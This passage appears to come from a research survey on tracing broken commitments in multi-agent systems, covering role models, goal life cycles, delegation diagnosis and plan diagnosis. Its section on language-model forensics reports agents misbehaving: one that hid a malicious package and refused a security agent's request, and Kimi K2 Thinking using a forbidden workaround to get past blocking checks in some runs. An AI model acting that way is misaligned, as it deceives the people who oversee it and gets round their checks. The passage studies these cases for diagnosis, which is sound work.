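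Other researchers have found the 14 modes useful but incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three case studies with the taxonomy, one of which fits no single mode cleanly. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a method that derives new categories from each system's own traces, including some specific to particular roles. The original taxonomy remained a strong baseline, however. *Maat* (2026) describes software that uses ordinary code to check agents' work against declared role boundaries, but there is little public evidence yet of how well it works.

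### One agent with conflicting roles

An agent that holds two roles may be unable to fulfil the duties of both. Moise deals with this by letting an agent hold two roles in a group only if the designer has declared them compatible. A designer could use this rule to stop an engineer from approving software they built.

Without such a rule, the separation holds only if the agents respect it. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an engineer agent was waiting for a governance agent to approve its build. The engineer could have written the approval file itself but declined, telling the governance agent that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine".

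A compatibility rule covers only the roles the designer has listed. It would not catch Singh's manager, because "father" is not a role in the firm. It would also miss a conflict between an agent's role and a private instruction from its principal. In another run, a release agent had a private instruction to cover up a malicious software package. It refused a security agent's request for the file that would have shown whether the package was present. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, and the release agent filed a decision to ship. The security agent's decision was correct but had no effect, because the agent had the duty to judge the release but no power to stop it.

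Holding two roles also makes a trace harder to read. Suppose the bank in the credit-card case runs its own courier service, so that one company is both the debtor and the creditor of the delivery commitment. If it announces "forget about the delivery", nobody can tell whether it is releasing the courier as the bank or cancelling as the courier. The company would naturally say it was a release, because a release leaves no violation. In both cases, the client still has a claim on the bank.

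### A duty that no role covers

A task sometimes fails because nobody had the duty to do a necessary part of it. In a legal scenario from the same study, a lead agent had to draft a fee letter, but several of the documents it needed were missing from its folder. The communications analyst had one of them, the commitment letter, but the lead contacted none of its three colleagues and reported that the document was not available. In a similar run, a lead explained that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable". Across the legal scenarios, leads were much more likely to contact colleagues when the task named the documents those colleagues held.

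If neither the role nor the task includes a duty to ask for missing documents, a lead who doesn't ask violates nothing in the formal models, although one can argue that asking is part of any lead's job. In the analysis of power, coordination and control, an agent is accountable only for tasks in the original plan. Nobody is then accountable for the gap in the letter, even if the lead's silence caused it.

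Software can find some gaps of this kind in advance. For example, a program can check that every goal in a JaCaMo specification belongs to a mission and that each mission has a norm assigning it to a role, but it cannot find a goal that the designer never wrote down.

A more general remedy is a role whose holder must take on any task that arises. Singh's 1999 paper offers a way to model this, in which the holder commits to the group that it will accept any request from a member. Each request creates a new commitment, so the holder has no fixed list of tasks. The remedy works only if a member notices the gap and makes a request.

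In the credit-card case, somebody needed to notice on day 7 that the courier's usual three days would be too long. The bank is the best candidate, since it owed the client the whole result, not just one step. If its role had included a duty to check progress and step in, it would have failed in that duty on day 7, a day before it broke its promise to the client.

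## Goals and how they relate to commitments

The bank in the credit-card case was committed to getting the client a card by day 8, whether it forgot the request or chased the courier every day. To tell these cases apart, an investigator also needs to know whether delivering the card was one of the bank's goals.

A goal is a condition that an agent is privately trying to bring about. Telang and colleagues write it as G(x, s, f), where x is the agent, s the success condition and f the failure condition. s and f cannot both be true, and the goal succeeds only if s comes true before f does. The bank's goal might be G(bank, card delivered by day 8, day 8 over without a card).

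It does not matter who makes a goal's success condition true, and the same holds for commitments. But the debtor and creditor both keep a record of a commitment, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. Agents cannot inspect each other's goals, and only the agent that holds a goal can drop it. Telang and colleagues therefore require a commitment's antecedent and consequent to be conditions in the world, not goals, so a bank can commit to the card's arrival but not to wanting it to arrive.

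A creditor need not have the antecedent as a goal either. An insurer may commit to paying a driver's medical bills if the driver is injured, but the driver does not normally aim to be injured.

In the model, goals also differ from desires in that an agent's goals must be consistent with one another, while its desires may conflict. An intention is a goal that the agent has activated.

### The life cycle of a goal

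The life cycle that Telang and colleagues use is a simpler version of one by Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a standard design for software agents.)

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Null | The agent has not considered the goal |
| Inactive | The agent has considered the goal but not begun to pursue it |
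| Active | The agent is pursuing the goal |
| Suspended | The agent has set the goal aside and may return to it |
| Satisfied | The success condition came true first |
| Failed | The failure condition came true first |
| Terminated | The agent dropped the goal |

The last three states are final. A commitment has no counterpart to the inactive state, because it is in force from the moment the debtor creates it. An agent can think about a goal for as long as it likes and drop it at any time without wronging anyone, whereas cancelling a detached commitment violates the commitment.

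### Rules an agent must follow and rules it may ignore

In the 2019 model, each agent has a *configuration* made up of its beliefs, its goals, and the commitments in which it is debtor or creditor. The system's configuration is the list of its agents' configurations. There is no central register of commitments.

*Life cycle rules* are mandatory and determine how a configuration changes when an agent learns something or acts on a goal or commitment. For example, if a customer's payment makes a commitment's antecedent true, the commitment becomes detached whether or not the merchant wants it to. Under these rules, an action on a goal never changes a commitment, or vice versa, so a merchant that loses interest in selling a camera is still bound by its offer until it cancels it.

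*Practical rules* are patterns of reasoning that connect goals and commitments. A designer can build them into an agent, but the agent may still ignore them. In each cycle, the agent observes its surroundings, updates its records under the life cycle rules, chooses among the practical rules that apply, and acts. It can apply at most one practical rule per cycle to each pair of a goal and a commitment.

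The camera sale from the account of commitments shows how the rules fit together:

1. *Entice.* The merchant has an active goal of being paid by Friday but cannot make the payment itself. It therefore creates C(merchant, customer, paid by Friday, delivered by the following Friday).
2. *Detach.* The customer considers a goal of paying and then activates it, presumably to get the merchant to deliver.
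3. The customer pays on Tuesday. Under the life cycle rules, the payment satisfies both agents' goals and detaches the commitment.
4. *Deliver.* The merchant considers a goal of getting the camera to the customer by the deadline, and activates it.
5. The camera arrives on time, which satisfies both the merchant's new goal and its commitment.

The merchant's original goal of being paid is its *end goal*, which it adopted by choice. The customer's goal of paying is a *means goal*, and the merchant's goal of delivering is a *discharge goal*, because achieving it discharges the commitment.

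*Withdraw offer* applies when the end goal has failed or the debtor has dropped it, and the commitment supports no other goal. The debtor then cancels the commitment. If the merchant decides on Monday to keep the camera, it can terminate the commitment by cancelling before the customer pays. Another rule then lets the customer drop its goal of paying.

Once a commitment is detached, these rules govern the debtor's side:

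| Rule | When it applies | What the debtor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Its goals are not enough to bring about the consequent | Considers the missing goals, then activates them |
| Suspend discharge goal | The commitment is suspended | Suspends the goal, unless another commitment needs it |
| Reactivate discharge goal | The commitment is detached and the goal suspended | Resumes the goal |
| Abandon discharge goal | The creditor has released the debtor, or the commitment is violated | Drops the goal, unless another commitment needs it |
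| Give up | No goal supports the consequent | Cancels the commitment, which violates it |

A debtor that owes something but has no goal of providing it may apply either *deliver* or *give up*. Telang and colleagues call an agent that delivers "honest". They include *give up* because an agent may be better off accepting a penalty than keeping its commitment.

### What the theorems guarantee

Telang and colleagues call a configuration *coherent* if its related goals and commitments match. Roughly, an active goal should have commitments that support it, a suspended goal should go with a suspended commitment, and a debtor whose commitment is detached should have active goals to discharge it.

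Their main result is that if an agent's configuration is incoherent at some point in a run, it will be coherent at some later point. Three theorems prove this under successively weaker assumptions. Theorem 1 assumes that no goal or commitment cycles, meaning that none switches endlessly between states such as active and suspended. Theorem 2 assumes this only for goals, because a commitment can cycle only if a related goal does. Theorem 3 assumes it only for end goals, because other goals cycle only if an end goal does.

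All three theorems also assume that agents use the practical rules, eventually apply an applicable rule, and work towards their goals and commitments so that each one reaches a final state. Under the last assumption, called fairness, a goal may still end by failing.

The theorems therefore do not show that agents achieve their goals or fulfil their commitments. Proving that all agents achieve their end goals would also require assuming that the agents are together capable of doing so, that they do not give up, and that their goals are jointly feasible. Telang and colleagues leave that proof to later work.

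### Coherence is not compliance

An agent can violate a commitment by following the rules. Suppose the merchant drops its goal of being paid on Tuesday morning, and the customer pays at noon. The payment detaches the commitment but does not revive the merchant's goal, because dropping a goal is permanent. The *withdraw offer* rule still applies. If the merchant follows that rule in the afternoon, it violates the commitment by canceling it after it has been detached. The customer has no warning, because the merchant sends no message when it drops a goal.

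The same thing can happen without unlucky timing. Suppose the merchant wants to sell a camera and a lens, and offers each to a different buyer. The first buyer pays for the camera, but the second lets the offer of the lens expire, so the merchant's goal of selling both fails. If the camera offer supports no other goal, a merchant following *withdraw offer* will cancel it, although the first buyer has already paid.

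In both cases the result counts as coherent. By definition, a commitment that no longer supports any end goal may be terminated, expired, satisfied or violated. (Read strictly, the 2019 article defines support only for goals that have not yet ended, so *withdraw offer* could never apply. But the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the rule applying after a goal has ended.)

A designer could close this gap by letting *withdraw offer* cancel only conditional commitments. The merchant would then have to deliver, obtain a release from the buyer, or break its commitment under *give up*. With the rules as written, a program that checks agents for coherence would pass a merchant that takes the money and cancels, so the program needs a separate check for violations.

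### A worked case: servicing aircraft engines

*Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, an earlier workshop paper by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, applies a simpler set of rules to a real business process. An airline wants an engine and a promise of servicing, and the manufacturer wants payment and a promise of regular reports on the engine's health. Each makes the other an offer under the *entice* rule, then adopts a goal of doing its own part under the *detach* rule.

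The airline then suspends its goal of getting the engine because of other priorities. It also suspends its offer to pay, and the manufacturer suspends its goal of supplying the engine. Later, the airline resumes its goal and its offer. The manufacturer resumes work, supplies the engine, and commits to servicing it on request and to paying a penalty if the engine is out of action. The airline pays and commits to the health reports. When the engine needs servicing, the airline requests it, which detaches the servicing commitment, and the manufacturer adopts and achieves a goal of servicing the engine.

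The run shows that the rules can guide two agents through a realistic contract in 23 steps, but nothing goes wrong, so it does not test the rules on a failure. An investigator could still use the record that the airline had suspended its offer, because without it the manufacturer's inactivity could look like neglect.

### What goals add to a trace

Suppose the bank's commitment to the client is violated at the end of day 8. The state of the bank's discharge goal just before the deadline distinguishes between several explanations.

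| Goal of delivering by day 8 | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Null | The bank never took up the goal |
| Inactive | It considered the goal but never began |
| Suspended | It put the goal aside for other work |
| Terminated | It dropped the goal |
| Active | It was still trying when time ran out |

The investigator needs the goal's history as well as its final state. When day 8 ends without a card, the failure condition becomes true, and the life cycle rules move the goal to *failed* whether it was inactive, suspended or active.

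The bank may also have pursued the wrong goal. If it only wanted the card to arrive eventually, it achieved its goal on day 10 but still violated its commitment. *Deliver* is meant to prevent this by requiring that the debtor's goals together be enough to bring about the consequent.

These differences affect the remedy but not what the bank owed. The bank may need a better way of registering requests if it never took up the goal, or a faster courier if it tried and failed. The trace does not show which of these happened. The bank's message to the office on day 4 suggests that it wanted a card printed, but not that it was aiming for day 8.

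The 2019 article uses "trace" to mean a sequence of whole configurations, each including every agent's beliefs and goals. An investigator with such a trace could look up the bank's goal. A real system records messages and actions, which contain much less information.

### What the 2019 model leaves out

Conditions can include deadlines, but the practical rules have no time limits of their own, and the theorems require only that agents apply the rules eventually. The bank's message on day 4 is an example of *detach*, since it made the office's promise binding, and the bank broke no rule by waiting three days to send it.

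The model leaves out the context group. It also leaves out delegation, so it cannot represent one courier handing its commitment to another. It assumes communication is synchronous, so debtor and creditor always have the same commitment on record. The model therefore cannot describe a dispute that begins with a lost or delayed message.

Telang and colleagues treat goals as the source of commitments. They acknowledge that commitments can also give rise to goals, as when an agent joins a society and takes its goals from the commitments that come with membership. An agent that adopts a role in an organisation gets its goals in much the same way.

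### Commitments to keep something true

The commitments described so far require the debtor to bring something about once, whereas a gardener who promises a green lawn all summer has to keep it green. Earlier researchers modeled this as a commitment to the statement "the lawn is always green", but then a single brown patch would violate the commitment, even if the gardener treated it the next day.

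Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (2021), introduced a separate form of commitment, S(x, y, l, m, d). The debtor x commits to the creditor y that, once the antecedent l is true, x will maintain the condition m until the discharge condition d comes true. If m becomes false but x can still restore it, as when a lawn turns brown, the commitment enters a new state, *sustain*. It returns to *detached* when m is true again. It is violated if m can no longer be restored, as when the lawn dies, or if the debtor cancels after the antecedent has come true.

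The 2021 paper returns to the aircraft engine example. The manufacturer commits to keeping the engine running until the contract expires and adopts a matching *maintenance goal*, which at first only requires monitoring. When the engine stops, the goal becomes active and the commitment moves to the *sustain* state. The manufacturer then adopts an ordinary goal of repairing the engine, achieves it and goes back to monitoring.

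This lets an investigator distinguish a lapse under repair from a broken promise. It is less helpful when the repair is slow. One theorem rules out a commitment remaining in *sustain* forever, but it sets no limit on how long the repair may take. A customer who needs the engine back within two days would need a separate commitment to that deadline.

The bank's role lacked a duty to check progress and step in. A maintenance commitment could also express that duty. From the request until the delivery, the bank would have to keep the card on course to arrive by day 8. On day 7, the courier was due to take three days, so the card was no longer on course. The commitment would have entered *sustain*, and the bank would have needed a goal of finding a faster courier.

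*Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) gives the full version of the theory. The theory assumes that the agents' observations agree and that debtor and creditor agree on the state of each commitment. It does not model the practical actions by which agents carry out their goals, so it covers whether goals and commitments match but not whether agents succeed.

### Inferring goals in language models

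An agent built on these rules keeps an explicit list of goals, which its owner could log. A language-model agent does not necessarily have one. It may write out its reasoning before it acts, but that text does not always accurately explain why it acted.

One alternative is to infer intention from choices. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intention in terms of its reasons for making a decision. It gives a subjective definition, based on the agent's own picture of the world, and a behavioural one. The two are equivalent if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would still choose well if its circumstances changed. This assumption fits poorly when the agent may have been confused.

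Several 2026 studies use experiments to investigate why a model did something harmful or suspicious, which they call "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* draws the central distinction between *misalignment*, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, and a *mistake*, in which it causes harm without realising it. The post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use only a particular tool and then corrupted the tool. The model broke the instruction, which could have been deliberate deception, but it stopped doing so when the researchers clarified what to do if the tool failed.

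Investigators usually read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the prompt or environment and rerunning the model many times. *Model Incrimination* used this method in six environments. It relied on independent experiments that supported the same explanation, because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action.

In one of their cases, Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes behaved like a debtor that avoids part of what it owes. It had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit its changes. Existing errors in the library blocked the commit, and the model was supposed to fix them first. In 13% of runs it used a forbidden workaround instead, sometimes after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

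The researchers first tested whether the model had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it would use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it believed that the errors should be left alone, it would sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. They concluded that the model took the shortcut on purpose.

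They then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it had something to hide, it would choose the narrower review more often after cheating. It did not. This is weak evidence that the model did not know the user would disapprove, because it may have recognised the test, missed the opportunity or been unwilling to cover up its cheating. There is good evidence that the model took shortcuts on purpose in this case, but it remains unclear whether it knew it was going against the user's wishes.

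A model's stated reasons can also mislead. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance, and the model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, the largest drop from any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the board but in only 23% when writing to a regulator, which does not suggest a general goal of exposing wrongdoing.

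Some failures may have no goal behind them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. They divide the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. If an agent misses a deadline in one run out of fifty for no consistent reason, asking whether it dropped its goal may not help explain the failure.

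All these methods work only if investigators can recreate the incident. They need at least the full message history and a copy of the files from that time, and even then the agent may have used outside services that have since changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that identified a more basic limit, which is that a model's decisions are not deterministic, so a rerun may not repeat what happened.

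If a language-model agent had handled the bank's card requests, an investigator could restart it from day 1 many times and repeat the client's deadline in the prompt for half the runs. If the reminder made it contact the office promptly, the agent had probably lost track of the deadline. If the reminder made no difference but the agent acted sooner when the paperwork was shorter, it was more likely avoiding effort. The investigator would also have to replay or simulate the messages from the client, the office and the courier, because live replies could change between runs and hide the effect of the reminder.

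## Finding the source of a broken commitment

Before asking why the bank was slow, an investigator has to establish that the fault lay with the bank and not with the office or the courier. To do this, the investigator works out the state of every commitment from the trace, checks that each debtor and creditor agreed on what was owed, and follows the broken commitment through the agents that took on parts of it.

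### Computing the state of a commitment

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, automate the first of these tasks. The event calculus is a logic for reasoning about how events change the world. Events happen at points in time, and they start and end *fluents*, which are conditions that hold over a stretch of time, such as a light being on. Its central rule is:

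holds_at(P, T) ← initiates(E, P, S) ∧ S < T ∧ ¬clipped(S, P, T)

Condition P holds at time T if some event E started it at an earlier time S and no event between S and T ended it.

Chesani and colleagues treat the state of a commitment as a fluent. A commitment is "active" from the event that detaches it until it is satisfied, cancelled, violated or released. The rules for moving between states are the same in every application, and the designer adds domain-specific rules, such as which event makes "delivered" true. In the credit-card case, the client's request makes the bank's commitment active, and no delivery satisfies it by the deadline. The monitor updates only when it receives an event, so it would not register the violation until the card arrived on day 10. To detect the violation on day 9, the designer would have to set an alarm for that day, which the monitor would treat as an event.

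Some modelling choices affect how an investigator should read the results. A commitment without a deadline can never be violated, because the debtor always has time left. A delivery made before the commitment became active does not fulfil it, although Telang and colleagues would accept such a delivery.

The rules also distinguish cancelling a commitment from violating it. In one example, a motorist has 30 days to pay a traffic fine but may contest it instead. Contesting the fine cancels the commitment to pay and creates a new one to supply evidence within five days. This works well for fines, but a bank that withdrew its promise on day 5 would also appear as "cancelled", whereas Telang and colleagues would record a violation. An investigator looking for broken promises should therefore check both cancelled and violated commitments.

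### Misbehaviour and misalignment

A single monitor that sees every event can apply these rules directly, but separate businesses usually have no such monitor. Each business keeps its own trace, so a commitment can appear violated in one trace and still open in another.

Kafalı and Torroni (2012), in *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions*, begin by asking whether the debtor failed to do what it owed or the two parties had different views of what that was. They call a failure to perform *misbehaviour* and a difference in views *misalignment*. Misbehaviour here implies nothing about intent.

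In their example, Federico orders a Harry Potter book from Amazon, which must deliver it within five days of the bank verifying his payment. The bank tells Federico on day 3 that it has verified the payment, but does not tell Amazon until day 5, so Federico expects the book by day 8 and Amazon plans to deliver it by day 10. Both have read the contract correctly, but on day 9 Federico believes Amazon has broken its promise, while Amazon believes it has a day left.

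The client and the bank have no such disagreement in the credit-card case, since both count from day 1. But if the client had posted the request on day 1 and the bank had received it on day 3, the bank could have thought a card delivered on day 10 was on time. The parties would then need a rule, or a ruling from their context group, on whether the seven days ran from posting or from receipt.

### How messages put agents out of step

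Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, show that agents can become misaligned when their messages cross, even if they are honest and agree on what every message means. A bookseller offers Alice a book for $12, hears nothing and repeats the offer just as she sends a rejection. The bookseller thinks the offer is closed because the rejection arrived last, while Alice thinks it is open because she received the second offer after sending her rejection. A payment can cross a cancellation in the same way, so that Alice thinks she paid in time and the bookseller thinks she paid too late.

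Chopra and Singh call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment holds, its debtor concludes the same. They do not require the reverse, because a debtor that believes it owes something extra does no harm. Their solution is a set of rules that agents can follow without waiting for each other's approval. The main ones are:

- Repeating an offer has no effect if the same commitment has already held. To renew a rejected offer, the seller must label it as a new one.
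- A rejection or cancellation also covers an offer that has not yet arrived.
- The creditor must tell the debtor when the antecedent comes true, and the debtor must tell the creditor when the consequent does.
- The protocol must fix in advance whether a payment overrides a cancellation that crosses it, or the reverse.

Chopra and Singh prove that agents following the full set of rules are aligned whenever no message is in transit and they have sent all the notifications they owe. The proof assumes that every message arrives and messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent.

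The second assumption fails on some networks. Suppose a seller offers one book, cancels that offer and then offers another, but the cancellation arrives last. Under the 2009 rules, the buyer combines the two offers into one stronger commitment. Cancelling the weaker commitment then has no effect, so the buyer expects both books while the seller is offering only the second.

*Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) removes the need for ordered delivery by assigning every commitment to a numbered transaction. Cancelling or releasing a transaction permanently ends all its commitments, whatever order the messages arrive in. The revised theory can also establish alignment for one commitment while messages about others are still in transit, which matters because a busy system may always have some messages in transit.

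Aligned agents can still end up with an unfair result. If a payment and a cancellation cross in transit under the 2015 rules, both sides conclude that the seller owes nothing, although the buyer has paid. The buyer would need a separate commitment to get a refund. The 2009 rules allow a protocol to favour the buyer, but then a buyer could read the cancellation, pay anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed. Chopra and Singh acknowledge that agents could cheat in this way but leave trust aside.

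Kafalı and Torroni consider the extra notifications excessive for large-scale commerce, where most transactions go well, and prefer to compare the parties' views only after something has gone wrong. They add that a late notification can itself cause a misalignment over deadlines. Chopra and Singh reply that agents with incomplete information need notifications to reason correctly, and suggest attaching them to other messages to save effort. Notifications also help an investigator, because they leave a record of when each party learned that a duty had become binding.

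### The diagnosis procedure

Under Kafalı and Torroni's procedure, a creditor that detects a violation asks the debtor for a diagnosis. The debtor searches its records for commitments with exactly the same consequent and compares their deadlines with the creditor's.

| What the agent finds | Result |
|---|---|
| No such commitment | Misalignment, with no other version to adopt |
| Its own version has a later deadline, is open or satisfied, and was not delegated | Misalignment over the deadline |
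| It delegated the task with a later deadline, and that commitment is open or satisfied | Misalignment over the deadline |
| Its commitment is violated and it did not delegate the task | Misbehaviour by this agent |
| It delegated the task with a later deadline, and that commitment is violated | Misbehaviour by this agent |
| It delegated the task with a deadline no later than the creditor's | The agent passes the question to the one it delegated to |

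In the last case, the next agent repeats the search and passes its answer back along the chain. Agents skip commitments that others have already examined, so the procedure ends even if the delegations form a circle. Because each agent may delegate a commitment to only one other agent, there is only one path to follow.

Kafalı and Torroni try the procedure on two versions of the book order. In the first, Amazon learns of the payment on day 5 and on day 7 asks the courier, UPS, to deliver within three days. When Federico complains on day 9, Amazon finds that UPS has until day 10 and reports a misalignment. Federico accepts the later deadline, and the book arrives on day 10.

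In the second version, the bank tells both parties about the payment on day 3, and on day 5 Amazon asks UPS to deliver by day 8. The book again arrives on day 10. Amazon finds nothing wrong with its own delegation and passes Federico's question to UPS. UPS finds that it violated a commitment it had not delegated, so the diagnosis is misbehaviour by UPS.

If there was one misbehaviour and no misalignment, the procedure identifies an agent that could have avoided the violation. If there were several faults, it reports only the first one it reaches because it assumes the others are consequences of that fault, which is not always true. For example, if Amazon gave UPS a deadline that was too late and UPS missed even that one, the procedure would report Amazon's fault and never examine UPS.

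### Six types of delegation

Because the procedure compares only commitments with the same consequent, it cannot connect the printing of a card with its delivery. Kafalı and Torroni's *Diagnosing Commitments* provides the missing link with a wider classification of delegations. It starts from an original commitment in which a merchant promises a customer to deliver goods once the customer pays:

C(merchant, customer, paid, delivered)

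Either party can then bring in a third agent, in one of six ways.

| Type | Example of the new commitment | Is the merchant still bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The courier commits to the customer to deliver if the customer pays | No |
| Weak explicit | The customer commits to paying the courier if the courier delivers | No |
| Implicit | The courier commits to the merchant to deliver if the merchant pays the delivery fee | Yes |
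| Weak implicit | The merchant commits to paying the courier a fee if the courier delivers | Yes |
| Antecedent | The customer's bank commits to the customer to make the payment if there is enough credit | Yes |
| Weak antecedent | The customer commits to having enough credit if the bank makes the payment | Yes |

Explicit delegation replaces the debtor, while implicit delegation is subcontracting. In both types of antecedent delegation, the customer gets help with the payment, so the merchant's duty does not change.

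In the weak types, the third agent has a reason to do the task but no obligation. Weak explicit delegation is the riskiest for the customer, because the merchant is no longer bound and the courier has promised nothing. If the goods never arrive, nobody has violated a commitment to deliver them.

An investigator may have to work out from the messages which type of delegation the agents used. Chopra and Singh's 2009 protocol makes this easier for explicit delegation. The old debtor instructs the new one, which then makes its own promise to the creditor. The old debtor stays bound unless it also sends the creditor a cancellation. If the trace contains no cancellation, the creditor can hold both debtors to the task.

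### Diagnosing the late credit card

The courier's commitment to the bank is an implicit delegation of the bank's commitment to the client. The office's commitment to print the card is an antecedent delegation of the courier's commitment, because the bank is the creditor in both and the courier has no duty to deliver the card until it is printed. The office's printing deadline therefore affects the bank's promise to deliver the card to the client.

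Printing and delivery were allowed three days each, so the bank had to confirm the request by day 2 (8 − 3 − 3) to be sure of keeping its promise. It confirmed on day 4. The office and the courier then met their deadlines, so the fault was in the bank's delegation. Kafalı and Torroni conclude that the bank should have confirmed earlier.

The card could still have arrived on time after the late confirmation, because on day 4 the bank could have asked the office and the courier to take two days each, though neither had to agree. Deciding whether the late confirmation was also a cause of the delay requires a counterfactual test, which considers what would have happened if the confirmation had come on time.

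The 2012 procedure would instead diagnose a misalignment. On day 9 the bank would find that its own commitment was violated and that the courier's was open until day 10, which matches the third row of the procedure's table. The client would then be invited to accept day 10 as the new deadline. But the client and the bank never disagreed about the deadline. Under the paper's definition of a correct diagnosis, a debtor has misbehaved if it delegated a commitment with too late a deadline and agrees that it violated that commitment.

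If the courier had missed its deadline too, the procedure would have counted the same delegation as misbehaviour by the bank from day 11. The bank would have acted no differently, so the verdict on it should not depend on whether its courier was punctual. An investigator can avoid this problem by checking whether the debtor and creditor agree on the original deadline before looking at delegations.

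### Comodo and improper delegations

In 2018 Kafalı and Torroni turned this kind of deadline check into a general method, called Comodo. It detects *improper delegations*, whose time limits do not fit within those of the original commitment, rather than identifying a culprit. An improper delegation makes a violation possible but not certain, so agents can run the check before anything has gone wrong.

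Commitments in Comodo can have absolute deadlines, such as "by day 8", or relative ones, such as "within three days of printing". When deadlines are relative, comparing two commitments at a time can miss a problem. The courier's three days seem to fit before the client's deadline until the end of day 5, but adding the office's three days reveals the problem on day 4, while the bank can still act. Comodo therefore also checks *causal delegations*, in which one commitment affects another through a third.

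No agent needs to know about every commitment. An agent that wants to check a commitment follows these rules:

1. If it knows of improper delegations of the commitment, it reports them.
2. If it knows of a proper delegation, it asks the agent that took on the task to check further, and combines that answer with the results for its other delegations.
3. If it knows of no delegations and is the creditor, it asks the debtor to check.
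4. If it knows of no delegations and is the debtor, it reports that it has found nothing.

Kafalı and Torroni prove that this procedure is sound and complete, assuming that each agent's reasoning software is too. *Soundness* means that an observer with complete knowledge would also find every improper delegation the agents report. *Completeness* means that for each improper delegation such an observer would find, some agent could start a check that finds it. However, a particular agent, such as the client, is not guaranteed to find every problem with a single request.

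The theorems also cover only improper delegations. If a courier accepts a suitable deadline and then loses the parcel, Comodo reports nothing, because the delegation was proper. The investigator would find that failure by monitoring the courier's commitment. When Comodo does report an improper delegation, the investigator still has to decide who was at fault. The debtor may have passed on the task too late, as the bank did, or the new agent may have insisted on more time.

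The case study is much like the credit-card case. At noon (hour 12), a customer pays Amazon for next-day delivery, so Amazon must deliver by hour 48. Amazon confirms the order to its packing office at hour 17, and the office packs it at hour 30. UPS has 24 hours from packing, so it may deliver as late as hour 54. When the parcel has not arrived by hour 48, the customer, who knows only about Amazon's commitment, asks Amazon to check. Amazon finds that the commitments of UPS and the packing office are both improper delegations.

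In a second run, Amazon confirms the order at hour 13 and the office packs it at hour 16. UPS must then deliver by hour 40, and the software reports no exception. (By the letter of the definition, the delegation to UPS is still improper, because UPS may deliver from hour 22 and the customer's delivery window opens at hour 24. Few customers would complain about that.)

The case study shows that the software can trace a late parcel to a badly timed delegation without giving the customer access to Amazon's contracts. The researchers designed this single example themselves, and they acknowledge that it does not establish how well the method works in other fields. The language also cannot express alternatives (such as delivery to either of two addresses) or a duty to keep something true over time.

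### Looking for faulty actions instead

Other researchers diagnose plans by looking for actions that did not have their expected effects. In a multi-agent plan, a team with a common goal divides up a set of actions, each with preconditions and expected effects. Nico Roos and Cees Witteveen defined a plan diagnosis as a set of actions that, if assumed to have gone wrong, would make the run consistent with what the agents observed.

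One failed action can make others fail. *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2014) therefore separates *primary* failures, which are caused by an outside event, from *secondary* failures, which happen because an earlier failure left an action without something it needed. Repairing the primary failures should in principle resolve the secondary ones.

In one example, an agent performs eight actions and finds that the last one failed. Several explanations fit its observations. Action 1 may have failed and caused actions 3, 5 and 8 to fail, or action 2 may have failed and caused 7 and 8 to fail. Actions 6 and 7 may have failed independently, or action 8 may have failed by itself because of an unknown event. The method selects the explanations with the fewest primary failures, which rules out the one that needs both 6 and 7. It can then set aside the unknown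 event as unlikely, which leaves action 1 or action 2 as the probable source.

Agents in this method often cannot see the results of their own actions, so they share observations. A robot that cannot tell whether it put down a box in the right place might ask the robot that is due to pick it up. The agents share observations rather than conclusions so that one agent's mistaken conclusions do not spread. Micalizio and Torasso tested the method in simulations with three to eight agents that moved, loaded and unloaded objects. In the hardest setting, the agents could observe the effects of only 30% of the actions. Micalizio and Torasso report that the method could still identify and explain failures when much of the system was hidden.

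If no agent can tell whether an action worked, the method treats it as failed, which keeps other agents from waiting indefinitely. This rule suits a team trying to finish its work, but it would be a poor way to assign blame, since an agent could be blamed merely because nobody saw what it did.

Suppose the office's printer jams and no card is ever printed. Plan diagnosis would identify the printing as the primary failure and might trace it to the jam. If the courier tried to deliver anyway, its failure would be secondary. Plan diagnosis would not establish that the office owed the bank a printed card. Monitoring the commitments would establish this and show that the office had violated its commitment. It would also show that the courier owed nothing, because its commitment never became detached. Both methods point to the printing step, but monitoring the commitments does not look for a physical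 cause.

The late credit card is different, because no action failed. Micalizio and Torasso's method makes no assumption about how long actions should take, so it would find nothing to diagnose. It also assumes that the plan would reach its goal if every action succeeded, but here the plan's timing was flawed.

### What the methods need

All these methods work only if someone has written down the duties or the plan in advance. The commitment methods need the terms of each contract, including its deadlines. Plan diagnosis needs every action's preconditions and effects, and a model of the events that could disrupt the plan. None of these methods can detect an unwritten duty, but the commitment methods can show that the bank's timing was inconsistent with its promise to the client, which is enough in this case.

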